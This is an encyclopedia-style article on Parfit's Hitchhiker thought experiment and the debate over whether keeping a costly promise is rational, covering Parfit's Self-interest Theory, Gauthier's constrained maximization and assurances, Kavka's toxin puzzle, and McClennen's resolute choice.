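# Parfit's Hitchhiker and the rationality of keeping a promise: Parfit, Gauthier and McClennen

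## Parfit's stranded driver and his own answer, 1984

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in the theory of rational choice. A traveller stranded in a desert can get a lift home only by promising to pay for it on arrival. Once he is home, paying gains him nothing. If at each point he does what is best for himself from that point on, he won't pay, and a driver who can foresee this won't give him the lift. So he does worse than someone who keeps his word. Some philosophers think that keeping the promise is rational even when the time comes to pay. Others think that it is merely useful to be a person who would keep it, and that paying is still a mistake.

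The case comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), who gives it one paragraph and no name as part of a larger argument about theories that defeat themselves. It is a problem of dynamic choice. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such problems as those in which a series of choices serves one's concerns badly although each choice seems well suited to them. Many stock examples involve preferences that change over time, like those of a saver who always wants one more indulgence before starting to save. In Parfit's case, only the traveller's options change. He always prefers a free ride home to a paid ride, and a paid ride to a night in the desert.

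Thomas Hobbes discussed the worry behind the case in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He defines justice as keeping valid covenants, and holds that covenants become valid only once a civil power can compel people to keep them. He then introduces a "Foole" who denies that justice exists. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, a study of the chapter, presents the Foole as turning Hobbes's own principle of self-interest against justice.

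A closer forerunner is the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise convincing. One desperate remedy is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. That would be a *precommitment*, an act that rules out a later choice or attaches a penalty to it, so that one's later self keeps to the plan. Schelling's retrospective note on the book is titled *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, but Parfit's traveller has no means of binding himself.

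### The case

The traveller in Parfit's story is a driver, not a hitchhiker in the usual sense. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he manages to stop the only other driver there, a stranger. He offers a great reward for a ride home, but he cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. The traveller is *transparent*, meaning that he cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is *never self-denying*, Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. The stranger does not believe the promise, and the traveller spends the night in the desert. In later retellings, such as the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he dies there.

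Someone who is never self-denying never knowingly acts against his own interests, but he need not be selfish. He may love his friends and often help them out of love, with no thought of his own advantage.

1. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for the traveller than not paying it.
2. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, so once home he would not pay.
3. He knows all this while he is still in the desert, so he knows that he would break any promise he made now.
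4. He cannot lie convincingly, so the driver knows it too.
5. The driver therefore does not believe him, and he gets no ride.
6. A trustworthy traveller, disposed to keep promises even at a cost to himself, would have got the ride.
7. The ride is worth more to him than the reward, so it is worse for him to be never self-denying than to be trustworthy.

Each stipulation rules out a way around the puzzle. If the traveller could deceive people, he would do best to seem trustworthy without being so, as Parfit grants later in the chapter. If he did not know his own character, he might promise sincerely, and the driver would see no blush. If the driver could sue him, or if cheating would make him miserable, paying would be ordinary prudence. Parfit considers transparency at least somewhat realistic. He observes that many people are bad liars, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors could put everyone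 in the same position.

One might object that the traveller could get home by simply deciding to keep the promise. Parfit replies that the traveller knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what is worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller *can* make the decision, he must believe that he will no longer be never self-denying when he has to pay. If he would believe this only if it were true, then he gets his ride only because he has stopped being never self-denying, and Parfit had said that this change would be better for him.

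The principle about deciding is hard to fault. The reply depends mainly on step 2, the prediction of what the traveller will do at home, and Parfit gets that prediction by stipulating the traveller's character. He has not yet shown that a *rational* traveller would have to have this character, and he needs a theory of rationality to do so.

### The Self-interest Theory

Parfit uses the case to test the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, the most rational ultimate aim for anyone is that his own life go as well for him as possible. Parfit draws several further claims from S, four of which matter here.

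- What each person has most reason to do is whatever would be best for himself.
- A person acts irrationally if he does something that he thinks will leave him worse off.
- Where the results are uncertain but he has beliefs about their probabilities, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit.
- The supremely rational disposition is that of someone who is never self-denying.

Parfit illustrates expected benefit with an act that has a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B and a one in ten chance of losing a benefit twice as great. Its expected benefit is (9/10 × B) − (1/10 × 2B), or seven-tenths of B. More generally, the *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in that sum. On *causal decision theory* (CDT), one should choose the act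 one can expect to bring about the best results. On *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, given all one already knows. The two theories can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Parfit's discussion does not depend on this difference.

S leaves open what makes a life go well. It might be happiness, the fulfilment of one's desires, or certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them. This is why Parfit needs the desert case, which does not invite an objection that his first example does. That example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would find her work boring, which would be worse still. On the view that only happiness matters, Kate would be worse off if she were never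 self-denying. But someone who thinks a good life consists in fulfilled desires can reply that Kate's overwork serves her strongest desire, and so may not be bad for her at all.

Both examples show that S is what Parfit calls *indirectly self-defeating*. A theory is indirectly self-defeating for a given person when his trying to achieve the aims it gives him causes those aims to be, on the whole, worse achieved. Parfit sets aside people who fail because they are incompetent, like the thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and often gets caught. The traveller, by contrast, never does anything that is worse for him than another act open to him, but he still spends the night in the desert because of what he is disposed to do.

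Parfit denies that S therefore fails in its own terms. S ranks being never self-denying as the most rational disposition, but the one aim it gives a person is that his life go well, not that he have this disposition. S also applies to changing one's own character, as it does to any other act. So if the traveller could make himself trustworthy before he flags the stranger down, S implies that he has most reason to do so, and that it would be irrational for him not to. His bad night comes from a disposition that, according to S, he has most reason to lose. Parfit compares him to a patient whose doctor advises him to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor's advice was not at fault.

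But suppose that he cannot change, and that his belief in S keeps him as he is. Here Parfit imagines a Satan who knows which theory of rationality is best and makes belief in it have bad effects by that theory's own standards. Since Satan could do this to any theory, the bad effects would not be evidence against the one he picked. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, makes a similar point about moral theories. Any sane moral theory requires us to avert disaster, and a demon could arrange things so that only abandoning the theory would avert it, but some sane moral theory must still be correct.

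This saves S from refuting itself, but it has a drawback. Suppose the traveller makes himself trustworthy, gets his ride, and pays. S implies that it was rational for him to become a person who pays, but that the payment itself is irrational, since he knows that it is worse for him.

### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

Many readers will doubt that it can be irrational to act on a motive if it was rational to acquire it and would have been irrational to get rid of it. Parfit answers with a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery.

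A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. The robber orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. If the owner gives in, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The owner remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*. He has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows a mouthful. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them for that reason. When the robber tortures him, he only asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, and he is unlikely to write down the number of the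 robber's car, so the robber's best course is to flee.

Parfit says that on any plausible theory it was rational for the owner to take the drug, and that it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. Yet what the owner does under the drug's influence is crazy. So it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, even though the acts it produces are irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*.

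The philosopher David Gauthier, who holds that paying the driver is itself rational, pointed out a flaw in the example. The owner's ravings benefit him because they convince the robber, so they count as rational even on S. Parfit repairs the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). The robber now sees the owner take the drug and already knows its effects, so the crazy behaviour does nothing more to convince him. The owner beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being in that state protects the family, but the acts themselves only do harm.

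With that repair, the counterexample refutes the principle that acts inherit rationality from the motives behind them, since a general principle can be refuted by a single case. But it does not show that paying the driver is irrational. The drugged man can no longer reason, whereas a trustworthy traveller who has reached home still can, and he pays because he said he would. As Chappell points out, in both cases the benefits can come from merely having a disposition, while acting on it only makes the agent worse off. The traveller got his ride because the driver could see that he would pay, and he gains nothing further by handing over the money.

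### Could S support the belief that paying is rational?

To make himself trustworthy, the traveller might first have to believe that keeping a promise is rational even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. Parfit calls this belief B. If everyone were transparent, each person would be better off having B, so S would imply that they should acquire it, if necessary by paying hypnotists who also made them forget the visit. Parfit reports that some philosophers take this as a reason to think that B is true. If they were right, they would have shown, starting from self-interest alone, that moral reasons can outweigh self-interested ones.

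Parfit's objection, which he owes to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is that S cannot support B whether S is true or false. B contradicts S, so if S is true, B is false. If S is false, B might be true, but a false theory that implies we should believe B does nothing to show that B is true. A false theory might equally imply that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat.

Parfit admits that some people he knows remain unpersuaded, and he gives them a further case. Two people who are transparent and never self-denying share a desert island. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would destroy the island. The slave's best remedy is to become a threat-ignorer and sincerely believe that ignoring threats is always rational, which very probably ends his slavery. But the bomber forgets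 this for a moment and repeats the old threat to get a coconut. The slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the belief but not to refuse.

This is a better test than the robbery, because the man who refuses is sane and acts on a considered view. A defender of B might object that the man's belief is no longer useful by the time he refuses, so S no longer recommends holding it. Parfit considers this defence in a note and replies that B also stops being useful whenever keeping a promise would be worse for the person who made it. This is true of the traveller once he is home. From then on S implies that he should give up B if he can, so even someone who thought that S's recommendation could make a belief true would have no argument left for paying.

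Parfit denies that the advantages of being trustworthy make it rational to keep a costly promise, but he does not claim to have shown that paying is irrational. He allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep such a promise, and he rejects S later in the book.

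## Gauthier's case for keeping the promise, 1986 to 1994

Gauthier gave two arguments that support the traveller's paying. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he claimed that it is in our interest to be disposed to keep certain agreements, and that acting on this disposition is therefore rational. His 1994 argument was about how a rational person deliberates. His own examples are prisoners and farmers, but both arguments also apply to the traveller in the desert.

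### Constrained maximization

The 1986 argument starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The desert case is similar, except that the driver moves first, so the traveller already has his ride when he chooses whether to pay.

Gauthier compares two kinds of player. A *straightforward maximizer* takes, at each choice, the act with the best expected consequences from then on. A *constrained maximizer* is disposed to keep to mutually beneficial arrangements with people whom he expects to do the same. Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that a constrained maximizer who thinks he is facing a straightforward one behaves straightforwardly himself, so that nobody can exploit him. He also holds out for nearly fair terms, since people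 would offer very little to someone known to accept any gain. According to Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, straightforward maximization remains the default, and constraint is roughly for situations where the default leaves people with an outcome that they could improve for someone without making anyone else worse off.

Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0, and that half the population are constrained maximizers. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones if everyone is transparent. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with those they take to be like themselves, so a straightforward maximizer never finds anyone to exploit and gets 1/3, while a constrained maximizer gets (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3), or 1/2. One could object that a straightforward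 maximizer would exploit the half who cooperate and get (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/3), or 2/3. Gauthier replies that the calculation depends on the false assumption that other people will cooperate whatever one's own disposition.

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, holds that a constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities he gets to choose, not from the choices he makes. This fits the traveller well, since he never gains anything by paying but gets into the car because he would pay.

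Real people are not transparent. Parfit had noticed that an earlier version of the argument assumed they were, and Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reports that Gauthier introduced translucency in response. Others can read a *translucent* person's disposition with better accuracy than guesswork would give, but not with certainty. Whether constraint is worthwhile then depends on three probabilities:

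- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him, while he recognises her and exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Write u″ for the value of cooperation and u′ for the value of no cooperation. Both kinds of player can count on u′ as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains a further u″ − u′ with probability rp, and loses u′ with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer gains a further 1 − u′ with probability rq. So constraint has the higher expected value if and only if

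rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′ > rq(1 − u′).

With u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, this reduces to rp > q(1 + r), or p/q > 1 + 1/r. The general condition that Esmaeili quotes from Gauthier gives the same result.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p/q must exceed 3 for constraint to be the better disposition. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constraint is worth about 0.43 compared with 0.40 for straightforwardness. If only a quarter are constrained, the threshold rises to 5, and the same skill at reading people is no longer enough, since constraint is worth 0.35 and straightforwardness about 0.37. Even if almost everyone is constrained, the ratio has to be about 2. Gauthier concludes that people have reason to get better at detecting sincerity.

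The traveller's situation is easier, because the driver has already done his part and cannot exploit him. Suppose a free ride is worth 10 to the traveller, a paid ride 8 and a night in the desert 0. Being trustworthy is then better for him if it makes the driver more than 1.25 times as likely to believe him. The driver can also exclude a cheat by driving off, which avoids a problem that Uzan-Milofsky raises about larger groups. If several athletes agree not to take steroids and one of them suspects a single rival of cheating, he cannot take steroids against that rival alone, so it is unclear how the honest athletes could exclude the cheat.

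*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that Gauthier specifies no mechanism by which someone becomes a constrained maximizer, and describes this part of his programme as the one readers have received most sceptically.

But Parfit's objection applies even if there is such a mechanism. All the calculations above compare the value of having one disposition with that of having another. To conclude that the traveller should pay, Gauthier also needs the claim, which MacIntosh summarises in *Two Gauthiers?*, that once one has rationally acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit denies this because he thinks a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, as the drug does in Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery.

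### Judging deliberation by its whole effect

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to supply the missing step using a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each does better if they harvest both fields together than if they work alone. The neighbour will help next week only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, has no particular feeling for his neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once his own harvest is in, helping would only make him worse off. If at each point he does whatever is best for him from then on, the neighbour can work out that he won't return the help, so the neighbour won't help him and both harvest alone.

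The farmer needs to give a sincere *assurance*, Gauthier's word for a statement that commits the speaker more than a report of intention would but lacks the moral weight of a promise. To be sincere, he must intend to do the act and believe that he will. A rational farmer who knows that he is rational can therefore give a sincere assurance only if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

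Gauthier imagines an objector who wants the farmer to get the neighbour's help without conceding that returning it is rational. If the farmer has a reason to return the help but a stronger reason not to, he already knows that he won't return it, and his assurance is insincere. The same is true if the reasons change in strength, so that helping looks best when he gives the assurance and worst when he has to honour it, provided he can foresee the change. The objector's remaining option is for the farmer to make himself believe, falsely, that returning the help is rational. This is Parfit's option, and Gauthier remarks in a footnote that the objector "might be Derek Parfit".

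Gauthier thinks this proposal gets its appeal from a parallel between action and belief. A belief is correct if it is true, whatever procedure led to it, and a false belief can be useful. Similarly, the objector judges each act by whether it is part of the best life open to the agent from that moment, and judges ways of deliberating by how well they lead to such acts. A way of deliberating that led the farmer to help would then be useful but mistaken, like a useful false belief.

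Gauthier denies that action has any such standard. The agent's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and a way of deliberating affects his life through both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. Someone who deliberates in a way that lets him honour assurances can give them, and so gets help with his harvest. Gauthier concludes that a deliberative procedure is rational if and only if using it does most to make one's life go well, counting both kinds of effect. An act is rational if such a procedure supports it, even if the agent knows that another act would now be better for him.

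This is a better answer to Parfit than the 1986 argument, because it no longer relies on the general principle that the drug case refutes. But Gauthier claims only that it is a mistake to accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim when another account avoids this, not that his objector's position is contradictory. Parfit would not be troubled by the charge, since he already accepts that the Self-interest Theory is indirectly self-defeating and denies that this counts against it. The dispute is over whether a theory of rationality has to be good to follow, or only has to be right about which act is best at each moment.

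### Which assurances to honour

A person who honoured every assurance would do badly, so Gauthier needs a rule for which ones to honour. He starts with *intentional compatibility*. An act is intentionally compatible with one's earlier acts if one could have performed each of them while intending to do this one. Failing to return the neighbour's help is incompatible with having sincerely assured him of it, because nobody can sincerely give that assurance while intending not to help. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, because one *could* have bought the ticket without meaning to use it, even though one *would* not have.

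Gauthier first considers a rule that allows only acts compatible with everything one has done before. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. The friend will hardly mind if he doesn't come. Breaking the promise is clearly rational, but the rule forbids it.

He then tries requiring compatibility only with one's earlier *rational* acts. This excuses the forgetful man, but it excuses others too easily. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when he should have known the seller would take $50. Offering so much was not rational, so on this version the buyer may take the goods and pay nothing. But a seller who knew the buyer reasoned this way would never deal with him.

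The version that Gauthier settles on, as a first approximation, compares honouring the assurance with having given none at all:

1. Work out how well one's life can be expected to go if one now does the best act that is compatible with the assurance.
2. Work out how well it would have gone if one had never given that assurance or any other like it.
3. If honouring the assurance leaves one at least as well off as never having given it, do the best compatible act.
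4. If it leaves one worse off, the assurance has proved foolish, and one should do whatever is now best.

The buyer should pay his $100 if the object is worth that much to him, although he could have got it for less. The forgetful man should go to prepare for his interview.

The traveller has reached home after sincerely assuring the driver that he would pay, and refusing to pay is incompatible with that assurance. On the figures used earlier, a paid ride is worth 8 to him, while the night in the desert he would have spent without giving any assurance is worth 0. So he should pay, even though a free ride would be worth 10. If panic made him offer twice what the driver would have accepted, he should still pay, provided the ride was worth that much to him.

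The rule also handles Parfit's island case, in which a slave makes himself ignore all threats and then dies because he refuses to hand over a coconut. Refusing leaves him worse off than if he had never committed himself to ignoring threats, when he would have been enslaved but alive. The refusal is therefore irrational under Gauthier's rule, as Parfit also holds, and the case does not count against paying the driver.

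MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that both of Gauthier's theories face the reversion problem, which arises when one person acts after others have responded to his disposition, as the traveller does once he is home. MacIntosh argues that the theories end up approving the same acts as ordinary maximizing. His remedy is for the agent to come to care more about keeping his word than about his original goals. A traveller who had done this would have a straightforward reason to pay, but Gauthier wanted to show that paying is rational even for someone who would still prefer to keep the money.

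### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier applies his rule to a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning intentions. You keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

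Kavka thinks drinking could not be rational, since by morning it brings only a day's illness. Gauthier thinks you should drink, because refusing is incompatible with the intention you formed, and a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither. To support this, he imagines that just before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of your intention, the money would be worth a very unpleasant night. So simply deciding to drink must be better still, since it gets you the same money without the night on the couch.

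The couch argument shows that it would be rational to make up your mind, if you could, but not that an unbound person has a reason to drink at eight. Gauthier accepts that his opponents will reply this way. He answers with his general complaint that their view gives a rational person the task of outwitting her own rationality. Michael Bratman does not accept that drinking is rational, and Gauthier cites his *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) for the disagreement. The puzzle is a harder test for Gauthier than the desert case because nobody loses anything if you don't drink the toxin. A traveller who refuses to pay cheats his rescuer, and that may be why many people feel he should pay.

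### Risk and threats

In the cases so far, anyone who honoured a sensible assurance ended up better off than if he had never given it. This may not be true when chance plays a part. In another of Gauthier's examples, luck determines how much the farmer gets from the arrangement, and he learns whether he has been lucky before he has to return the help.

| Outcome | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
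| Neither helps | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, good luck (probability .8) | 8 | 10 |
| Both help, bad luck (probability .2) | 0 | 10 |
| Neighbour helps, farmer does not | 10 | 0 |

Giving an unconditional assurance and honouring it has an expected value for the farmer of (.8 × 8) + (.2 × 0), or 6.4, which is better than the 5 he gets without giving it. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance gives him 0, and he would have had 5 if he had never given it, so on Gauthier's rule he should not help. He can foresee this, so the only assurance he can sincerely give is that he will help if his luck is good. That assurance is worth (.8 × 10) + (.2 × 0), or 8, to the neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping. They therefore harvest alone, although an unconditional assurance would have raised both their expectations.

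In a version of the desert case with the same structure, the driver isn't sure his car will get through and wants payment for trying. If the car breaks down and the traveller spends the night in the desert, paying would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing. He therefore cannot sincerely promise to pay for the attempt, even when it is well worth the price.

Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, raises this difficulty for every theory that judges a plan by whether the agent fares better for having it. She argues that the trouble Gauthier saw with threats also affects risky assurances, and explores whether such theories could escape it by adopting the Chance Benefit Thesis, that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. The unlucky farmer would then have received a benefit from his neighbour, an 80 per cent chance of a good result. But keeping his word leaves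 him with 0, and he would have had 5 without the assurance, so the thesis helps only if having had that chance is worth at least 5. It is hard to see how a chance that has already come to nothing could make his life go that much better.

Threats normally fail Gauthier's test even without bad luck. Suppose that the neighbour plans to stop helping to maintain a shared lane, and the farmer threatens to let the whole lane decay in response, although the farmer would rather maintain it alone than have no lane. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the farmer without a lane, whereas he would have had one if he had never made the threat. So carrying it out is irrational, and he cannot sincerely make it. In 1984 Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence on the principle that an act is rational if it was rational to form the intention to do it. He withdrew this defence ten years later because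 someone whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, while a farmer whose neighbour has come to help learns no such thing. A general policy can still make some threats rational. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose by retaliating today but still be better off than if it had never had the policy, and on Gauthier's rule it should then retaliate. No policy can justify a threat if carrying it out would be so disastrous that it outweighed everything the policy had gained.

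A policy can justify honouring a risky assurance in the same way. A farmer who makes many such arrangements can honour the ones that turn out badly for him if his policy of honouring them leaves him better off overall. The traveller who promised to pay for a failed attempt has this justification only if he already had a policy that covered the promise and gains more from it on other occasions than he now owes the driver.

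## McClennen's resolute choice, 1985 to 2026

The philosopher Edward McClennen began with one person who makes a plan and later wants to drop it, whereas Gauthier's arguments begin with dealings between two people. McClennen first applied his idea, *resolute choice*, to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1985 and developed it in the book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen (1993) explains it with a two-step choice in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*.

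### The two-step tree

The agent can stop at the first step and get outcome o3, or go on and choose between o1 and o2 at the second step. At the start she prefers o1 to o3, and o3 to o2. But she can foresee that at the second step she will prefer o2 to o1, even though she will have learned nothing new.

McClennen takes the problem from a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz, who illustrated it with Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses wants to sail straight home past the Sirens' island (o1), but he expects that he will want to follow them (o2) once he hears their song. He can plan for this in three ways.

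- A *myopic* chooser plans for o1 and ignores what she will want later. She goes on, changes her mind and ends up with o2, which she liked least at the start.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that she would take o2 at the second step. She concludes that she cannot get o1, so she stops and takes o3.
- A *resolute* chooser plans for o1, goes on, and takes o1 at the second step because that was her plan.

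Precommitment is one way of being sophisticated. Suppose the agent can pay someone to choose o1 for her, with instructions that she cannot take back. Then o3 is o1 minus the fee. Ulysses does something similar when he has himself tied to the mast and tells his crew to ignore any later orders.

A resolute chooser carries out her plan if events turn out as she expected when she adopted it, but she may reconsider if she learns something new about the outcomes. McClennen is concerned with people who are able to carry out their plans but reconsider them at every step. He therefore sets aside one reading of the Ulysses story, in which the Sirens' song overpowers Ulysses' will as an addictive drug might.

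### Separability

McClennen denies that anyone who cares about consequences has to take o2 at the second step. Caring about consequences means judging options by one's preferences among their outcomes, and here the agent's earlier preferences, which favour o1, conflict with her later ones, which favour o2.

A further principle, *separability*, settles the matter in favour of o2. It requires that, at any point in a plan, the agent choose and carry out whatever she would if she faced the same remaining choices and outcomes with no earlier choices behind her.

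If the agent faced a fresh choice between o1 and o2 at the later time, she would take o2, so separability requires her to take o2 in the original problem too. If she must also fit her plans to what she will actually do, she cannot plan for o1. The standard method of solving such problems, which starts from the last choice and works backwards, also relies on separability, because it evaluates the end of a plan in isolation from the rest.

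### The cost of binding oneself

McClennen's case against separability is pragmatic. Decision theorists already reject myopic choice because it leads to avoidable losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades he has the computer he started with and three dollars less.

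Sophisticated choosers avoid such traps, but they spend resources on binding devices, give up some freedom, and may find themselves bound when circumstances change. Ulysses, for instance, can do nothing if his crew mutinies while he is tied to the mast. A resolute chooser gets o1 without any of these drawbacks. If the device costs money, her earlier and later selves would both rather keep the money, so both are better off if she carries out the plan without the device.

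McClennen concludes that a fully rational person would not need precommitment devices in these cases. He regards weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality, and advice about precommitment as advice for people who are not fully rational. He grants that the losses would be no objection to sophisticated choice if nobody could avoid them, so his argument depends on whether people can really be resolute.

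### The tree in the desert

Parfit's traveller is not quite in Ulysses's position, because his preferences never reverse. A two-person game in the 1993 article is a closer match.

Player A can opt out at the start, which gives both players 3. If A goes ahead, B can play safe, which gives both 2, or cooperate. If B cooperates, A chooses between an outcome that gives both players 4 and one that gives A 5 and B 1. B would cooperate if she were sure that A would settle for 4. But if A always chooses what is best for her from that point on, A will take the 5. B can work this out and would play safe, so A opts out. Both get 3 when they could have had 4, entirely because of how A chooses. McClennen says that A is in conflict with her own future self.

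In the 1988 paper on Gauthier, McClennen considers why A should plan for 4 when she has preferred 5 all along. He grants that the agent would most like to be trusted and then defect, but if people are transparent, nobody trusts a person who would do that. The traveller likewise prefers a free ride to a paid one, but has no plan that would get him a free ride. On the figures used earlier, planning to pay gets him a ride worth 8, and planning not to pay gets him a night in the desert worth 0. A resolute traveller plans to pay, and then pays. If he followed separability instead, he would treat the choice at home as if he had simply woken up there with the money in his pocket, and he would keep it.

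A sophisticated traveller would look for a way to bind himself to pay. If doing so reduced his payoff by 1, he would end up with 7, but Parfit's desert has no such device, so the traveller gets 0. A myopic traveller would sincerely intend to pay and then change his mind at home. He would fool a driver who could read only his present intentions, but not one who could predict what he would do. Parfit rules out the myopic case by stipulating that the traveller knows his own character.

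Transparency matters more here than in the story of Ulysses, who would gain by being resolute even if nobody could read his mind. A traveller who is a perfect liar can plan to ride without paying, which is worth 10 to him, so the advice to adopt the best plan and carry it out gives him no reason to pay. McClennen discusses hidden wrongdoing using Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible. He thinks that if everyone had such a ring, and each person lost more from other people's rings than he gained from his own, it would not be rational to be disposed to use them. But that argument needs everyone to be in the same position, and in the desert only the traveller has a chance to cheat.

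### The difference from Gauthier

McClennen and Gauthier agree that a rational person can keep to an arrangement when breaking it would now serve him better, but they disagree about how to describe him. Gauthier's constrained maximizer holds back from the act with the best consequences. McClennen thinks the name "constrained maximizer" is misleading, because on his own account a rational agent never acts against his preferences among acts at the time of choice. Those preferences depend on the plan he is carrying out. The traveller would rather keep the money if he compared the two outcomes on their own, but he prefers to pay as the last step of the plan that got him home.

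This could seem like a trick, since inventing a suitable preference can make almost any behaviour look preferred. McClennen notes, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that some preferences that vary with context do appear irrational, but he suggests that in some situations such preferences are useful "and hence rational". In 1993 he adds that his agent has a reason to treat her plans as binding, which is that doing so helps her achieve what she already wants, rather than just happening to enjoy sticking to plans. Michael Bratman has moved in a similar direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his more recent work suggests that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, it may also put pressure on her to change her present preferences.

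McClennen's version avoids the awkward claim that a rational person acts against his own preferences. But it is no less vulnerable to Parfit's objection. Parfit rejects the inference from "useful" to "rational" for dispositions, and he would reject it for preferences too.

### Can people be resolute?

In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book, McClennen considers the objection that people cannot carry out resolute plans. On this view, they can make resolutions, but at the second step they will always choose as they would if starting afresh. Anyone who tried to be resolute would then end up like a myopic chooser. The comparison of losses would also fail, since a sophisticated chooser loses nothing by passing up a plan that nobody could follow.

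One argument for this objection is that only an agent's present preferences can cause her present choice. McClennen replies that this does not settle what she now prefers or why, and that she may have a present reason to carry out an earlier plan. He also points out that only her own habit of choosing separably keeps a sophisticated chooser from the better outcome. Decision theorists assume that people can give up myopic choice once they understand that it leaves them worse off, so McClennen thinks the theorists should assume the same about sophisticated choice.

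Becoming resolute is harder than ceasing to be myopic. To stop being myopic, a person only has to predict her later choices and plan around them, and she still does what seems best at every step. To be resolute, she has to choose differently at the end, when she already has the benefits of planning. McClennen allows that the case for being resolute is weaker for someone who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally. Parfit's traveller does not just doubt himself, since he knows that he is never self-denying. McClennen can agree that such a man cannot promise sincerely, but he would deny that a rational traveller must be like him.

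### Why the later self should go along

Even if the traveller is able to pay, he may ask why he should do what his earlier self decided. Adrian Piper discusses McClennen's answer in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, using a woman called Irene who wants to diet. Irene expects to abandon the diet later, so she is inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Piper gives the three outcomes these values:

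| | Stick to diet | Wire jaw shut | Abandon diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when tempted | 3 | 1 | 5 |

When tempted, Irene would most like to abandon the diet, but she would rather stick to it than have her jaw wired. She knows that her earlier self would have had it wired if she had not trusted the later Irene to keep going. Both selves therefore prefer the diet to the wiring. Piper suggests that the later Irene realises she has avoided something worse, and that gratitude and relief may motivate her to comply.

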